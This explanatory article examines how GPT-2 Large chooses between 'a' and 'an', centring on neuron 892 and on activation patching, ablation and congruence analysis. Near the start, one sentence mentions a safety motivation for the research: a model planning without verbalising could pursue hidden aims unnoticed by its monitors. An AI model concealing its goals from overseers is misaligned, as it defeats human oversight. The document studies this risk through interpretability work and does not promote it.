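# The "an" neuron in GPT-2 and how language models choose between "a" and "an"

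## Why the choice between "a" and "an" is a useful test

The English indefinite article is "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. Spelling is only a rough guide to the right form. For example, "university" takes "a" because it starts with a "y" sound, and "hour" takes "an" because its "h" is silent. English speakers choose the right form without thinking, even before a word they have just learned, because they generally have the next word in mind when they say the article.

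A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction, one short piece at a time. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave a family of models called Qwen-3 the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". "An accountant" and "a bookkeeper" both complete it well, but the model has to write the article first, and whether the article is right depends on a word the model has not yet written. That word, called the coming word here, is usually a noun but sometimes an adjective, as in "an honest bookkeeper".

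The choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient test of whether a model works out a word before writing it, because there are only two possible answers, the rule is exact, and the right answer depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen are also interested in such planning for safety reasons, since a model that can plan without putting the plan into words might pursue hidden aims without alerting the people who monitor its output. In earlier work, from 2023, researchers studying GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, found a single neuron whose activity pushes the model towards "an". The finding left open what activates the neuron.

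### Inside the model, just before the article

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has about 50,000 entries. Most common words are a single token that includes the space in front, so the token for the article is " an". The same token can also begin a longer word, as when " an" followed by "tagonist" makes " antagonist". A high score for " an" therefore doesn't always mean that the model is predicting the article. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, encountered this problem when they counted which tokens follow each article in Wikipedia, and they excluded every case where the next token did not begin with a space.

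Tokens also don't show pronunciation. The model receives the token " hour" as a vocabulary number, without letters or sounds, so anything it has learned about the silent "h" must come from how people use the word in writing, including which article they put before it.

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and about 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token in the text so far, it keeps a vector of 1,280 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer works in two steps, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes as a read followed by a compute. First, 20 attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, does the computing with 5,120 neurons, which makes 184,320 across the whole model. Each neuron has input weights, which determine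 which pattern in the residual stream makes it fire, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when it does.

After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the residual stream (after a final rescaling) with a vector for each token in its list. The result is that token's logit, a raw score, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the accountant sentence the place where this matters is " is", the last token before the article, or article position. Everything that bears on the choice has to be in the residual stream there by the end of the last layer. Researchers mostly track one number at that spot, the logit difference:

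$$d = \text{logit}(\text{" an"}) - \text{logit}(\text{" a"}), \qquad \frac{P(\text{" an"})}{P(\text{" a"})} = e^{d}$$

At d = 0 the two articles are equally likely, and at d = 2.3 " an" is about ten times as likely as " a". The measure leaves out all other tokens, which isolates the choice between the articles, but d can be large even when both articles are unlikely.

### Restoring a part and removing a part

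To find out which components produce a given d, researchers change the model's internal values while it runs. The main technique, activation patching, requires two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for " an" because the expected noun is "accountant", while "Someone who studies living organisms is" calls for " a" because the expected noun is "biologist". The experimenter runs the model on the accountant prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the biologist prompt and replaces one value, such as a neuron's output, with the saved one. After the rest of the computation runs, the experimenter checks how far d has moved towards " an".

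One can also patch in the other direction, putting a value from the biologist run into the accountant run and checking whether the probability of " an" collapses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring a component in a failing run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it in a succeeding run tests whether the behaviour needs it, and neither result implies the other.

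Their explanation uses logic gates. Suppose the model needs both "financial" and "records" to predict "accountant" (an AND gate), and a separate attention head retrieves each word. Restoring one head in a failing run has no effect because the other is still missing, but breaking either head in a successful run harms the prediction. Now suppose each of two neurons can make the model predict " an" on its own (an OR gate). Restoring either neuron works, but removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough. An experimenter who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither neuron mattered.

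Results from restoring a neuron's saved value are also easy to misread when the neuron is late in the network. That value already reflects all the earlier computation that fed into it, so restoring it alone can bring back the whole behaviour. This shows that the neuron passes the answer on, but not how the model reached the answer, which is most of what needs explaining for a neuron that promotes " an".

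Ablation is simpler than patching. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and checks how much worse the model performs. This needs no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average value. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, because it puts the network into states that ordinary text would not produce. Some of the drop in performance may come from that alone. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. In some models, when an experimenter ablates an attention head, other heads that had been contributing little compensate for it. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these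 backup heads restored about 70% of the loss, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The accountant and biologist prompts both need an article next, so components that represent this need have roughly the same values in both runs, and swapping them has little effect. Patching therefore identifies the components that tell the professions apart, and strictly only for prompts like these.

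### Three ways to arrive at "an"

Suppose a model completes the accountant sentence with " an". At least three quite different things may have happened inside it.

The simplest explanation is that the model chooses the article without first choosing a noun. Sentences about money and records often continue with "an accountant" or "an auditor", so the model could have learned a direct link from words like "financial" to a higher score for " an". If this surface-cue account is right, switching off any representation of "accountant" at the article position should leave d unchanged. If swapping one represented noun for another flips the article, that is strong evidence against the account. Being able to read the noun from the residual stream would be much weaker evidence, since the model could represent the noun but still use only the cues to choose the article.

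On the noun-first account, the model represents "accountant" before it writes anything, and that representation raises the score of " an". Hanna and Ameisen use "planning" only for cases like this, where a representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and a lead-up that fits it. To support this account, researchers must show both that the model represents the noun at the article position and that changing the represented noun changes the article.

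Hanna and Ameisen also ran a behavioral test in which they supplied the wrong article and had the models continue. Given the right article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time. Given the wrong one, the best models still produced it 30–40% of the time, writing phrases such as "a accountant", where chance would be close to zero. So the article doesn't fully determine the noun. This is weaker support for the noun-first account than it looks, though, because the description of the job is still in the context and the model could be working out the noun only after the article.

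A noun-first model might have memorised the article for each word, such as " an" for "accountant" and " a" for "biologist", or it might rely on a property that all vowel-initial words share. Kim and Lee's central question is which of these models do. The classic way to test this in people is the "wug" test, which the psychologist Jean Berko published in 1958. English speakers readily give the plural of the made-up noun "wug", which they cannot have memorised. Kim and Lee built an equivalent test for models using invented tokens, for which no model can have stored an article.

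Another possibility is that the model has stored "an accountant" as a single phrase that spans several tokens, much as a fluent speaker may treat "of course" as one word. In that case, " an" is just the first piece of the phrase, and the model has not worked back from a noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection themselves. They reply that larger Qwen-3 models also get the verb right in items such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the continuation is "is 1" and a stored phrase is a much less plausible explanation.

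The reply is partly convincing, but it concerns a different construction. Hanna and Ameisen themselves think that models learn such abilities one task at a time, with no common mechanism, so success with "is" and "are" does not rule out stored phrases for articles. Invented words are a more direct test, because a model cannot have stored a phrase containing a word it has never seen. If the model still chooses the article that fits the word's first sound, stored phrases cannot be the explanation. If it handles "an accountant" well but falls back to "a" before rare or invented nouns that need "an", stored phrases are the more likely explanation.

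A model could also mix these routes, with cues supplying part of d and a noun supplying the rest. The experiments mostly measure effect sizes, and a partial effect may mean that a route contributes only part of d.

### Why next-token training can favour an early noun

It may seem odd that a model would represent a noun before its turn, given that training scores every prediction on the immediate next token and nothing else. But the noun helps with that very token. The probability of " an" is a sum over the words that could come after it:

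$$P(\text{" an"} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w} P(\text{" an" followed by } w \mid \text{context})$$

An invented example shows how much a model gains by using context to choose the article. Suppose the next token is certain to be " a" or " an", and the context gives the word after it a 70% chance of being "accountant", a 5% chance of being "auditor" and a 25% chance of being "bookkeeper" or "clerk". The best possible prediction gives " an" 75%. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, so the average penalty here is 0.56 for a model that gives " an" 75% and 1.26 for one that disregards the context and gives " an" a flat 20%.

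So training rewards the model for anticipating likely nouns as soon as it predicts the article. But the reward depends only on the 75%, not on how the model reaches it, so a direct link from "financial" to " an" would be rewarded equally if it were equally accurate. Using the noun is probably more efficient, because the model has to predict it one token later anyway and can reuse it across many contexts.

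Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" for when a model computes something that doesn't help with the current token but will help with later ones. In their alternative, "breadcrumbs", the features that most help with the current token also happen to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained models "myopically", blocking the training signal that normally runs from later predictions back to the computations at earlier positions. This should badly hurt the performance of a model that depends on pre-caching. At the scale of small GPT-2 models, they found little sign of pre-caching in ordinary language, though it grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A noun that is active at the article position fits the breadcrumbs description, since it immediately helps the model choose between "a" and "an".

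Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source. A model applies the same weights at every position, so something it learns where it is useful can also appear where it is not. They also studied sparse features in Google's Gemma 2, which are directions that an auxiliary model learns so that each tends to represent one concept. They switched these features off one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to forecasting upcoming tokens than the features that mattered right away. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, although their measure describes the finished model and doesn't show how each feature arose during training. So if a model represents a noun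 before choosing "a" or "an", that does not prove it is sacrificing accuracy on the current prediction to help with a later word.

The reward for planning is also limited. During training, the model always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. If it predicts " a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that one token and then given the correct " an", so it never has to continue from the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output might strengthen it.

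### "A" is the safe guess

Even that one-token penalty is rare, because "a" is much more common than "an". Among the distinct tokens that Kim and Lee kept from their Wikipedia count, about four take "a" for every one that takes "an", though this ratio doesn't reflect how often each token occurs. Hanna and Ameisen's test set is similarly skewed, with 353 items that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an". A program that always answered "a" would score 77% on it without representing any nouns.

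The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, behave like that program and answer "a" every time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report success separately for "a" items and "an" items. For most purposes the "an" items are more informative, because the model has to go against its default to get them right.

The same applies to experiments that interfere with the model. If somebody removes the representation of "biologist" and the model still writes " a", the output doesn't show whether the noun played no part in the choice or the model lost the noun and defaulted to the more common article. Using equal numbers of the two articles, such as the 50,000 examples of each that Kim and Lee collected for one experiment, keeps the greater frequency of "a" from skewing the score, but it doesn't remove the model's own bias towards "a".

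## The patching experiment that found the neuron

In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo entered a 48-hour hackathon on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". Their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, won, and they later expanded it into a longer write-up. They didn't fully answer their question, but they found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that moves the model about halfway from " a" to " an" on the prompt they studied.

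### A prompt that leads to "an"

Activation patching needs a prompt on which the model prefers " an", and Miller and Neo had trouble finding one. They began with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but gave up on it because they couldn't get it to make " an" its top prediction. They suspect that smaller models default to " a" because it is more common. The two smallest Qwen-3 models also default to " a".

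The prompt that eventually worked with GPT-2 Large was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave " an" a 64% probability of being the next token.

The prompt includes the pear sentence because "picked" can be followed by many things besides an article. Without that sentence, the model made other predictions, such as "picked up". With it, the model can continue a pattern in which someone climbs a tree and picks a fruit from it. The pear sentence also makes the test harder in one way, because a model that simply copied "picked a" would write " a" again. To prefer " an", GPT-2 Large has to continue the pattern but change the article to suit the new fruit.

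In another way, the prompt is easier than the accountant sentence, because "apple" is already in the text. The model doesn't have to work out the noun from a description of the job, as it does with "accountant". So the experiment examines how a model chooses the article for a noun already in the prompt. It doesn't test whether the model can work out a noun that isn't given before writing the article.

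Miller and Neo made the contrasting prompt by replacing "apple" with "lemon", which makes " a" the right article. In patching, the apple prompt is the "clean" prompt and the lemon prompt is the "corrupted" one. In a summary, clementneo describes the design as inspired by indirect object identification (IOI), an earlier task in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Changing one name in that sentence changes the right answer.

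The two prompts differ only in the name of the second fruit. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal values are identical in the two runs before that word. Any later difference between the runs must come from the changed word.

### Where "an" overtakes "a"

Before patching anything, Miller and Neo looked at how the preference for " an" develops inside the model. They used a technique called the logit lens. Normally a model converts its residual stream into logits only once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a logit difference for each layer:

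$$d_\ell = (e_{\text{an}} - e_{\text{a}}) \cdot \text{norm}(x_\ell)$$

Here x is the residual stream at " picked" after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling, and the two e's are the vectors for " an" and " a". GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token.

On the apple prompt, the early and middle layers moved the model towards " a". The difference d then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31, the 32nd of the model's 36 layers (numbering starts at 0). One reader estimated from the published plot that the layer raised d by about 1.5, which would multiply the odds of " an" against " a" by about 4.5.

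Miller and Neo think the first 30 or so layers mostly predict that an indefinite article comes next. That alone lowers d because " a" is the more common article, and the model corrects for the particular fruit only at layer 31. This is plausible, but they offered it as an expectation and did not test it.

The logit lens also misses information that the model has not yet turned into a score for a token. If a layer copies "apple" to the article position but doesn't yet turn it into a preference for " an", d barely changes, even though the later choice may depend entirely on that step. Patching can detect the step because it lets the rest of the model run and measures the result at the end.

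### From layers to a single neuron

Miller and Neo then patched values from the apple run into the lemon run, taking the output of one layer's attention heads or of one MLP at a time. They scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two prompts it closed:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means the patch gave the lemon run the same logit difference as the apple run, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards " a".

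A patch that scores 50% may or may not change the model's answer, as two invented examples show. Suppose d is 1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt, a gap of 4. A patch that raises d on the lemon prompt to −1 closes half the gap, so R = 0.5. But " a" would still be about 2.7 times as likely as " an", so the model would still write " a". If d were instead 3 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, a patch with the same score would raise d on the lemon prompt to 1, and the model would switch to " an".

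The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The result for layer 0 probably has little to do with articles. Researchers had often seen that GPT-2 Small performs terribly on almost any text without its first MLP. Neel Nanda, who wrote the patching guide with Heimersheim, tentatively suggests that this MLP helps turn each token into a vector, and that later layers read the token's identity mainly from the MLP's output. If so, restoring that output at the fruit's position is much like changing "lemon" back to "apple", which would explain why it brings back " an". Attention in layer 0 also mattered, but Miller and Neo could not explain why.

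Attention in layer 26 also had a clear effect. Miller and Neo think this is where the model moves information about "apple" to the position of " picked". The results suggest that the first layer processes the name of the fruit, layer 26 copies that information to that position, and layer 31 turns it into a preference for " an". This sequence is plausible, but the layer scores do not establish the links between the steps. Showing that the information from layer 26 has its effect through layer 31 would require restoring layer 26 while holding layer 31 at its lemon values. Miller and Neo mostly set attention aside after this.

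Miller and Neo turned instead to the individual neurons of layer 31. The neurons in an MLP all take their input from the residual stream and not from each other, so replacing one neuron's activation doesn't change the others in that layer. Miller and Neo could therefore restore the 5,120 neurons one at a time. Nanda, one of the hackathon's judges, wrote in his feedback on the entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before and was surprised it worked.

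A single neuron, number 892, recovered 50% of the logit difference. Restoring the whole MLP, with neuron 892 included, recovered 49%.

The other 5,119 neurons together contributed roughly minus one percentage point. Miller and Neo concluded that the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful", which is true of the total but not necessarily of each neuron. Some may have favoured " an" and others " a" by about the same amount. Any that raised both articles equally would also score near zero.

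It is unusual for one neuron to account for a whole layer's effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes a similar search in a smaller GPT-2 model, which had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one. Most of the 3,072 neurons in the MLP examined there also had little effect, but the right answer came only from the sum of several neurons, each of which raised the scores of some years and lowered those of others.

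The difference probably comes from the tasks. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires, so it can change the vector's size but not its direction. That is enough to favor one of two articles over the other, but not to predict the years, because the set of correct answers changes with the starting year.

### Why the two methods disagree about layer 31

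The reader who estimated the jump of 1.5 pointed out that neuron 892 seemed to contribute only about 0.4 on the patching plot, and asked what supplied the other 1.1. Miller and Neo replied that the two plots use different units. The logit lens plot is in logits, while the patching score is a fraction of the gap between the two prompts, so you can't subtract one from the other.

On the logit lens plot, layer 31 seems to account for the model's entire shift to " an", yet restoring its MLP recovers only 49% of the difference. They pointed this out themselves but weren't sure of the reason. They suggested that on the lemon prompt the layer 33 MLP adds a good deal to the score of " a", and that restoring layer 31 does little to prevent this.

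This would fit with how patching works. Patching layer 31 replaces its values with those from the apple run, but the rest of the residual stream still comes from the lemon run, including whatever layer 26 copied about the lemon. The last four layers read that mixture and may still push the prediction towards " a". The logit lens plot uses only the apple prompt, so the later layers receive no information about a lemon.

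The two methods also measure different quantities. The logit lens measures how much layer 31 adds to d on one prompt, while patching depends on how much more it adds on the apple prompt than on the lemon prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the layer adds 1.5 on the apple prompt and subtracts 0.5 on the lemon prompt, so it contributes 2 to the gap between them. If the whole gap is 4, restoring the layer recovers about half of it, even though the logit lens plot for the apple prompt shows one large jump at layer 31 and little change elsewhere.

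*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports a large family of neurons in the late layers that raise or lower the scores of related tokens, such as single-digit numbers. The neurons that lower scores typically sit in later layers than the ones that raise them. This gives some indirect support to the idea that something after layer 31 lowers " an", but it is only a general pattern. Miller and Neo also proposed something slightly different, that layer 33 raises " a". They could have tested this directly by restoring layers 31 and 33 together, but they report no such run.

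### How much selection went into the result

Another reader asked whether the result might come from p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting the one that came out well. The choice between "a" and "an" is so convenient to study that Miller and Neo might have tried a set of simple tasks and kept the one with a striking neuron. Nanda had also asked in his feedback how many things they had tried.

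Miller and Neo answered that they had no special reason for choosing "a" and "an". It was the first thing they investigated, and they continued because they were excited that a single neuron had such a large effect. We have only their word for this, but it is easy to believe, since their 48-hour deadline left little time to work through a list of tasks.

The researchers searched for a prompt where GPT-2 Large strongly preferred " an", which the model rarely does. Whatever promotes " an" is likely to be unusually effective on such a prompt, so the neuron's share of the effect there may not be typical.

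They also picked the neuron with the highest score out of 5,120. Anyone who repeats the patch should get the same 50%, because GPT-2 computes its logits without randomness. Luck is therefore less of a worry than in most sciences, where the largest of thousands of measurements is partly due to chance and would shrink if the experiment were repeated. But the neuron's rank may not hold on other prompts. With "orange" in place of "apple", or with a sentence about an hour and a minute, another neuron might come first, or several might share the effect. The entry's five competition ratings reflect the same strength and weakness, since clementneo placed first for reproducibility and eleventh for generality.

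Miller and Neo wrote that patching can establish the neuron's importance only for this particular prompt, and that they therefore also examined its output weights and its behaviour on a large body of other text.

### Restoring the neuron and needing it

For this one prompt, the experiment is solid evidence that the neuron causes the model to favor " an" over " a". Miller and Neo changed only a single number in the lemon run, the neuron's activation, and the logit difference d moved halfway toward " an". That difference would also have risen if the neuron had lowered the logit for " a" and left " an" alone, but the neuron's output weights line up with the vector for " an", which shows that it raises " an" directly.

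Miller and Neo also call the neuron "crucial" for predicting " an", which suggests that the model would do badly without it. Restoring a neuron can't show that, because something else in the model may do the same job, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel sound once the model has written "an". This is the reverse of the choice that Miller and Neo studied, because the article is already written and the next word has to match it.

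The model depends on the group as a whole. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. When Shilov and colleagues set the six neurons to zero, the top prediction became "crucial", at 33%, which doesn't fit after "an". They repeated this on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. The median was 4.99. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

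They then tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with all the other MLP neurons in those six layers switched off except four that matter on a large share of text. The average divergence from the original predictions was 4.56 with none of the six active, 0.68 with only the strongest active, and 0.06 with all six active. On a scale like Miller and Neo's, the strongest neuron alone recovers about 86% of the effect, more than neuron 892 does.

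But when Shilov and colleagues removed this strongest neuron and kept the other five, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so the model made practically the same predictions without it. Removing a second neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. They describe this as "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another.

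These results don't show whether neuron 892 is also dispensable, since it belongs to a different model and has a different job. Even within Llama, not every neuron has a backup. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A high score for restoring a neuron doesn't show whether that neuron has a backup.

### The missing ablation

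The direct test is to remove neuron 892 and see whether GPT-2 Large still writes " an". Miller and Neo's write-up doesn't include this test. Their hackathon notebook had something close to it, and one judge listed "ablation" among the strengths of clementneo's entry. But they had flipped the sign of the neuron's activation instead of setting it to zero, which Nanda pointed out is not ablation in the usual sense.

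Setting the neuron's activation to zero and flipping its sign are quite different interventions. If the neuron fires with strength a and has output weights w, it adds a·w to the residual stream. Setting it to zero removes that contribution. Flipping the sign makes the neuron add −a·w, so the stream changes by twice as much and the neuron now pushes against " an". Flipping also puts the model in a state it hardly ever reaches on ordinary text, because GPT-2's neurons rarely have clearly negative activations. Any resulting drop in " an" could therefore overstate how much the model relies on the neuron. Nanda considered the patching the most convincing part of the notebook.

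No published study appears to have filled the gap since. Neo came closest in a follow-up with Cohen and Barez, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which cites the " an" neuron and examines similar neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, which include layer 31. But the three researchers removed attention heads that feed such neurons, not the neurons themselves. Hanna and Ameisen ablated features that affect the choice between "a" and "an", but in Qwen-3, and Kim and Lee worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

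No one seems to have independently replicated the apple and lemon experiment either. Nanda wrote that he would love to see the result replicated on other models and expected this to be fairly easy with TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside language models.

There is some reason to expect that removing neuron 892 would make a difference. Running Miller and Neo's patch in reverse, by giving the neuron its lemon value during the apple run, would subtract from the residual stream exactly the vector that the original patch added. The other neurons in layer 31 would not change, since they don't receive neuron 892's output. If the outputs of the last four layers didn't change either, and the final rescaling stayed about the same, d would fall by about half of the gap between the prompts. For d to stay the same, those four layers would have to compensate for the loss. Llama has more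 layers that could compensate, because 17 follow the last of the six neurons.

Even a fall of that size might not change the article, as the invented numbers used earlier for the recovery score illustrate. If d is 3 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, losing half of the gap leaves d at 1, and the model still prefers " an". If d is 1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt, the same loss leaves d at −1, and the model writes " a". Running the reverse patch on a varied set of prompts that call for "an" would show how often the choice depends on neuron 892.

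## What the neuron writes and when it fires in ordinary text

Restoring neuron 892 closed half of the gap between the apple and lemon prompts, but both prompts are about picking fruit. Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens of mixed text to see when the neuron fires. They also compared its output weights with the vectors for the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary to see what the neuron adds when it fires.

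### Ten million tokens of mixed text

The investigation began with Neuroscope, a website that Nanda built. For each neuron in GPT-2, it shows the passages from a large dataset on which the neuron fires most strongly. Neuron 892 fires most strongly on tokens that come just before " an". But Neuroscope shows only the top 20 passages, so it can miss other kinds of tokens on which a neuron fires more weakly.

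To cover the whole range, Miller and Neo used pile-10k, a sample of a large and varied text collection called The Pile, cut into prompts of 1,024 tokens. At every position they recorded how strongly the neuron fired and whether " an" had a higher logit than every other token. They then sorted the positions into narrow bins by activation and plotted one number for each bin:

$$\text{share in bin} = \frac{\text{positions in the bin where " an" ranks first}}{\text{all positions in the bin}}$$

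The vertical axis shows the proportion of cases in which " an" is the model's top prediction, not the average probability of " an" or how often the text actually continued with " an".

The share of positions where " an" is the top prediction rises with the neuron's activation, somewhat noisily, until it reaches 100%. So the link between the neuron and " an" isn't limited to text about fruit trees. But the top of the curve is based on few cases, because the model ranked " an" first at only about 1,500 of the dataset's 10 million positions. The bins where " an" always ranks first therefore contain at most 1,500 positions in total.

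The curve also can't show how often the model ranks " an" first when the neuron is quiet, only that strong firing goes with " an". Suppose neuron 892 were almost silent in 1,000 of those 1,500 cases. Those cases would fall into bins that hold millions of other positions and would raise the share there by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to see on the plot. Measuring how strongly the neuron fired in each of the 1,500 cases would settle this.

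### Why " an" so rarely comes first

The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, eight times as often as the model ranked it as the most likely next token. Miller and Neo conclude that GPT-2 Large "systematically under-predicts" the token, which would explain why they had trouble finding a prompt.

That doesn't follow from the two counts, because a token can be quite likely without ever being the most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article comes next in two kinds of context. In the first, the noun after it is nearly certain to be a word like "apple". In the second, almost any noun could follow, and one in five begins with a vowel sound.

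| Position | How many | Probability of " an" | Times " an" really follows | Times " an" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel-initial word nearly certain | 1,500 | 90% | 1,350 | 1,500 |
| Noun wide open | 53,250 | 20% | 10,650 | 0 |
| Total | 54,750 | | 12,000 | 1,500 |

This model is perfectly calibrated (" an" follows exactly as often as its probabilities imply), but it still reproduces both of Miller and Neo's counts. In the open positions, it is right to rank " a" first every time. Across all these positions, it would produce " an" 12,000 times if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, but only 1,500 times if it always chose its top prediction.

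A fair test of whether GPT-2 Large under-predicts " an" would add up the probability it gives " an" at all 10 million positions and compare the total with the 12,000 actual occurrences. Miller and Neo report only how often " an" was the top prediction, so the model may be biased against " an" or just unsure which noun is coming. The smallest Qwen-3 models show bias more clearly, because they always answer " a" even though Hanna and Ameisen's sentences leave little doubt about the noun.

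### Congruence

A neuron can fire before a word without promoting it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that lower the scores of years fire far more often when the next token is a year. They suspect that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and suppress the prediction. On Neuroscope, a neuron that suppressed " an" in this way could look much like one that promoted it.

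The output weights tell the two apart. Miller and Neo took the dot product of the neuron's output weights w with the vector e for a token t, and called it the congruence of the neuron with the token:

$$c_t = w \cdot e_t$$

Since the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream when it fires with strength a, it adds a times its congruence to each token's score, before the final rescaling. That rescaling divides the stream by its spread σ, the standard deviation of its 1,280 numbers. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the neuron's direct effect on a logit and on the logit difference d is

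$$\Delta\text{logit}_t \approx \frac{a\,c_t}{\sigma}, \qquad \Delta d \approx \frac{a\,(c_{\text{an}} - c_{\text{a}})}{\sigma}$$

For example, with a = 4, σ = 10, and congruences of 6 with " an" and 1 with " a", the neuron raises the logit of " an" by 2.4 and that of " a" by 0.4. So d rises by 2, which multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by about 7.4. A neuron with a congruence of 6 with both articles would make both more likely but would not affect the choice between them.

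Neuron 892 has much higher congruence with " an" than with tokens such as " any" and " had". Among all tokens, a few have far higher congruence than the rest, and " an" has the highest. Miller and Neo interpret this to mean that the neuron basically adds the vector for " an" to the residual stream.

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read input tokens and to score output tokens, so Miller and Neo could measure the neuron's effect on the output by comparing it with the input embedding. Many other models have separate input and output vectors, and for those the comparison would have to use the output vectors. To test whether neurons line up with tokens only because GPT-2 shares its vectors, Gurnee and colleagues examined five Pythia models, which have separate sets, and found largely the same pattern of neurons promoting and suppressing tokens.

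The division by σ is a more serious complication, because a neuron can change σ itself, and congruence doesn't measure that effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but almost no congruence with any token. When they forced it to fire harder, σ rose sharply and all the logits moved closer together. The model became less certain, though the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

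This matters little for the choice between two articles, because a change in σ scales d but can't reverse its sign. A neuron that acted only through σ could therefore never turn " a" into " an". The four layers after layer 31 can affect the choice, however, because their outputs can depend on what neuron 892 wrote. Congruence measures only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, so it misses this indirect effect.

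### Other tokens, other neurons

The other tokens that stand out for neuron 892 are mostly variants of the same word: " An" and "An" with a capital, and "an" without the space in front. Each is a separate token in the model's vocabulary. Miller and Neo also mention " Ancients", which shares only its first letters with the article. The neuron seems to promote a particular spelling at least as much as a particular part of speech.

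These other tokens may account for some of the noise in the pile-10k curve. At the start of a sentence, the neuron could fire and the model correctly rank " An" first, but this would appear as a miss in the plot. Miller and Neo suspect the effect is small because the capitalised forms are much rarer than " an", and "an" without the leading space has a clearly lower congruence than the other three.

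Several other neurons are also fairly congruent with " an", though neuron 892 is far ahead of them all. Miller and Neo suggest that the model sometimes uses those neurons to predict " an". If so, " an" could be the model's top prediction even when neuron 892 has a low activation, a case the binned plot can't reveal. GPT-2 Large would also have some capacity to predict " an" if neuron 892 were removed, though the weights alone aren't enough to tell whether the other neurons would fire when needed.

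### The search for one neuron per token

Miller and Neo needed a carefully chosen prompt and thousands of patches to find the neuron. Congruence can be calculated from the model's weights alone, so they asked whether they could use it to find similar neurons for other tokens.

For each token, they first found the neuron with the highest congruence and measured its lead over the runner-up. A large lead would suggest that the model relies on that one neuron for the token. The search turned up neuron 1921 in layer 28 for " though", but its activation plot on pile-10k was much messier than the one for " an". Neuroscope showed that the neuron fires before both " though" and " however", so cases where it fired and the model chose " however" were counted as failures in the plot.

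The search had checked that no other neuron was as congruent with " though", but not whether this neuron was congruent with other tokens. So Miller and Neo made the test run both ways. They kept only pairs in which the neuron was the token's best match and the token was the neuron's best match, and scored each pair by multiplying its two leads:

$$\text{score}(n,t) = \left(c_{n,t} - \max_{n' \neq n} c_{n',t}\right) \times \left(c_{n,t} - \max_{t' \neq t} c_{n,t'}\right)$$

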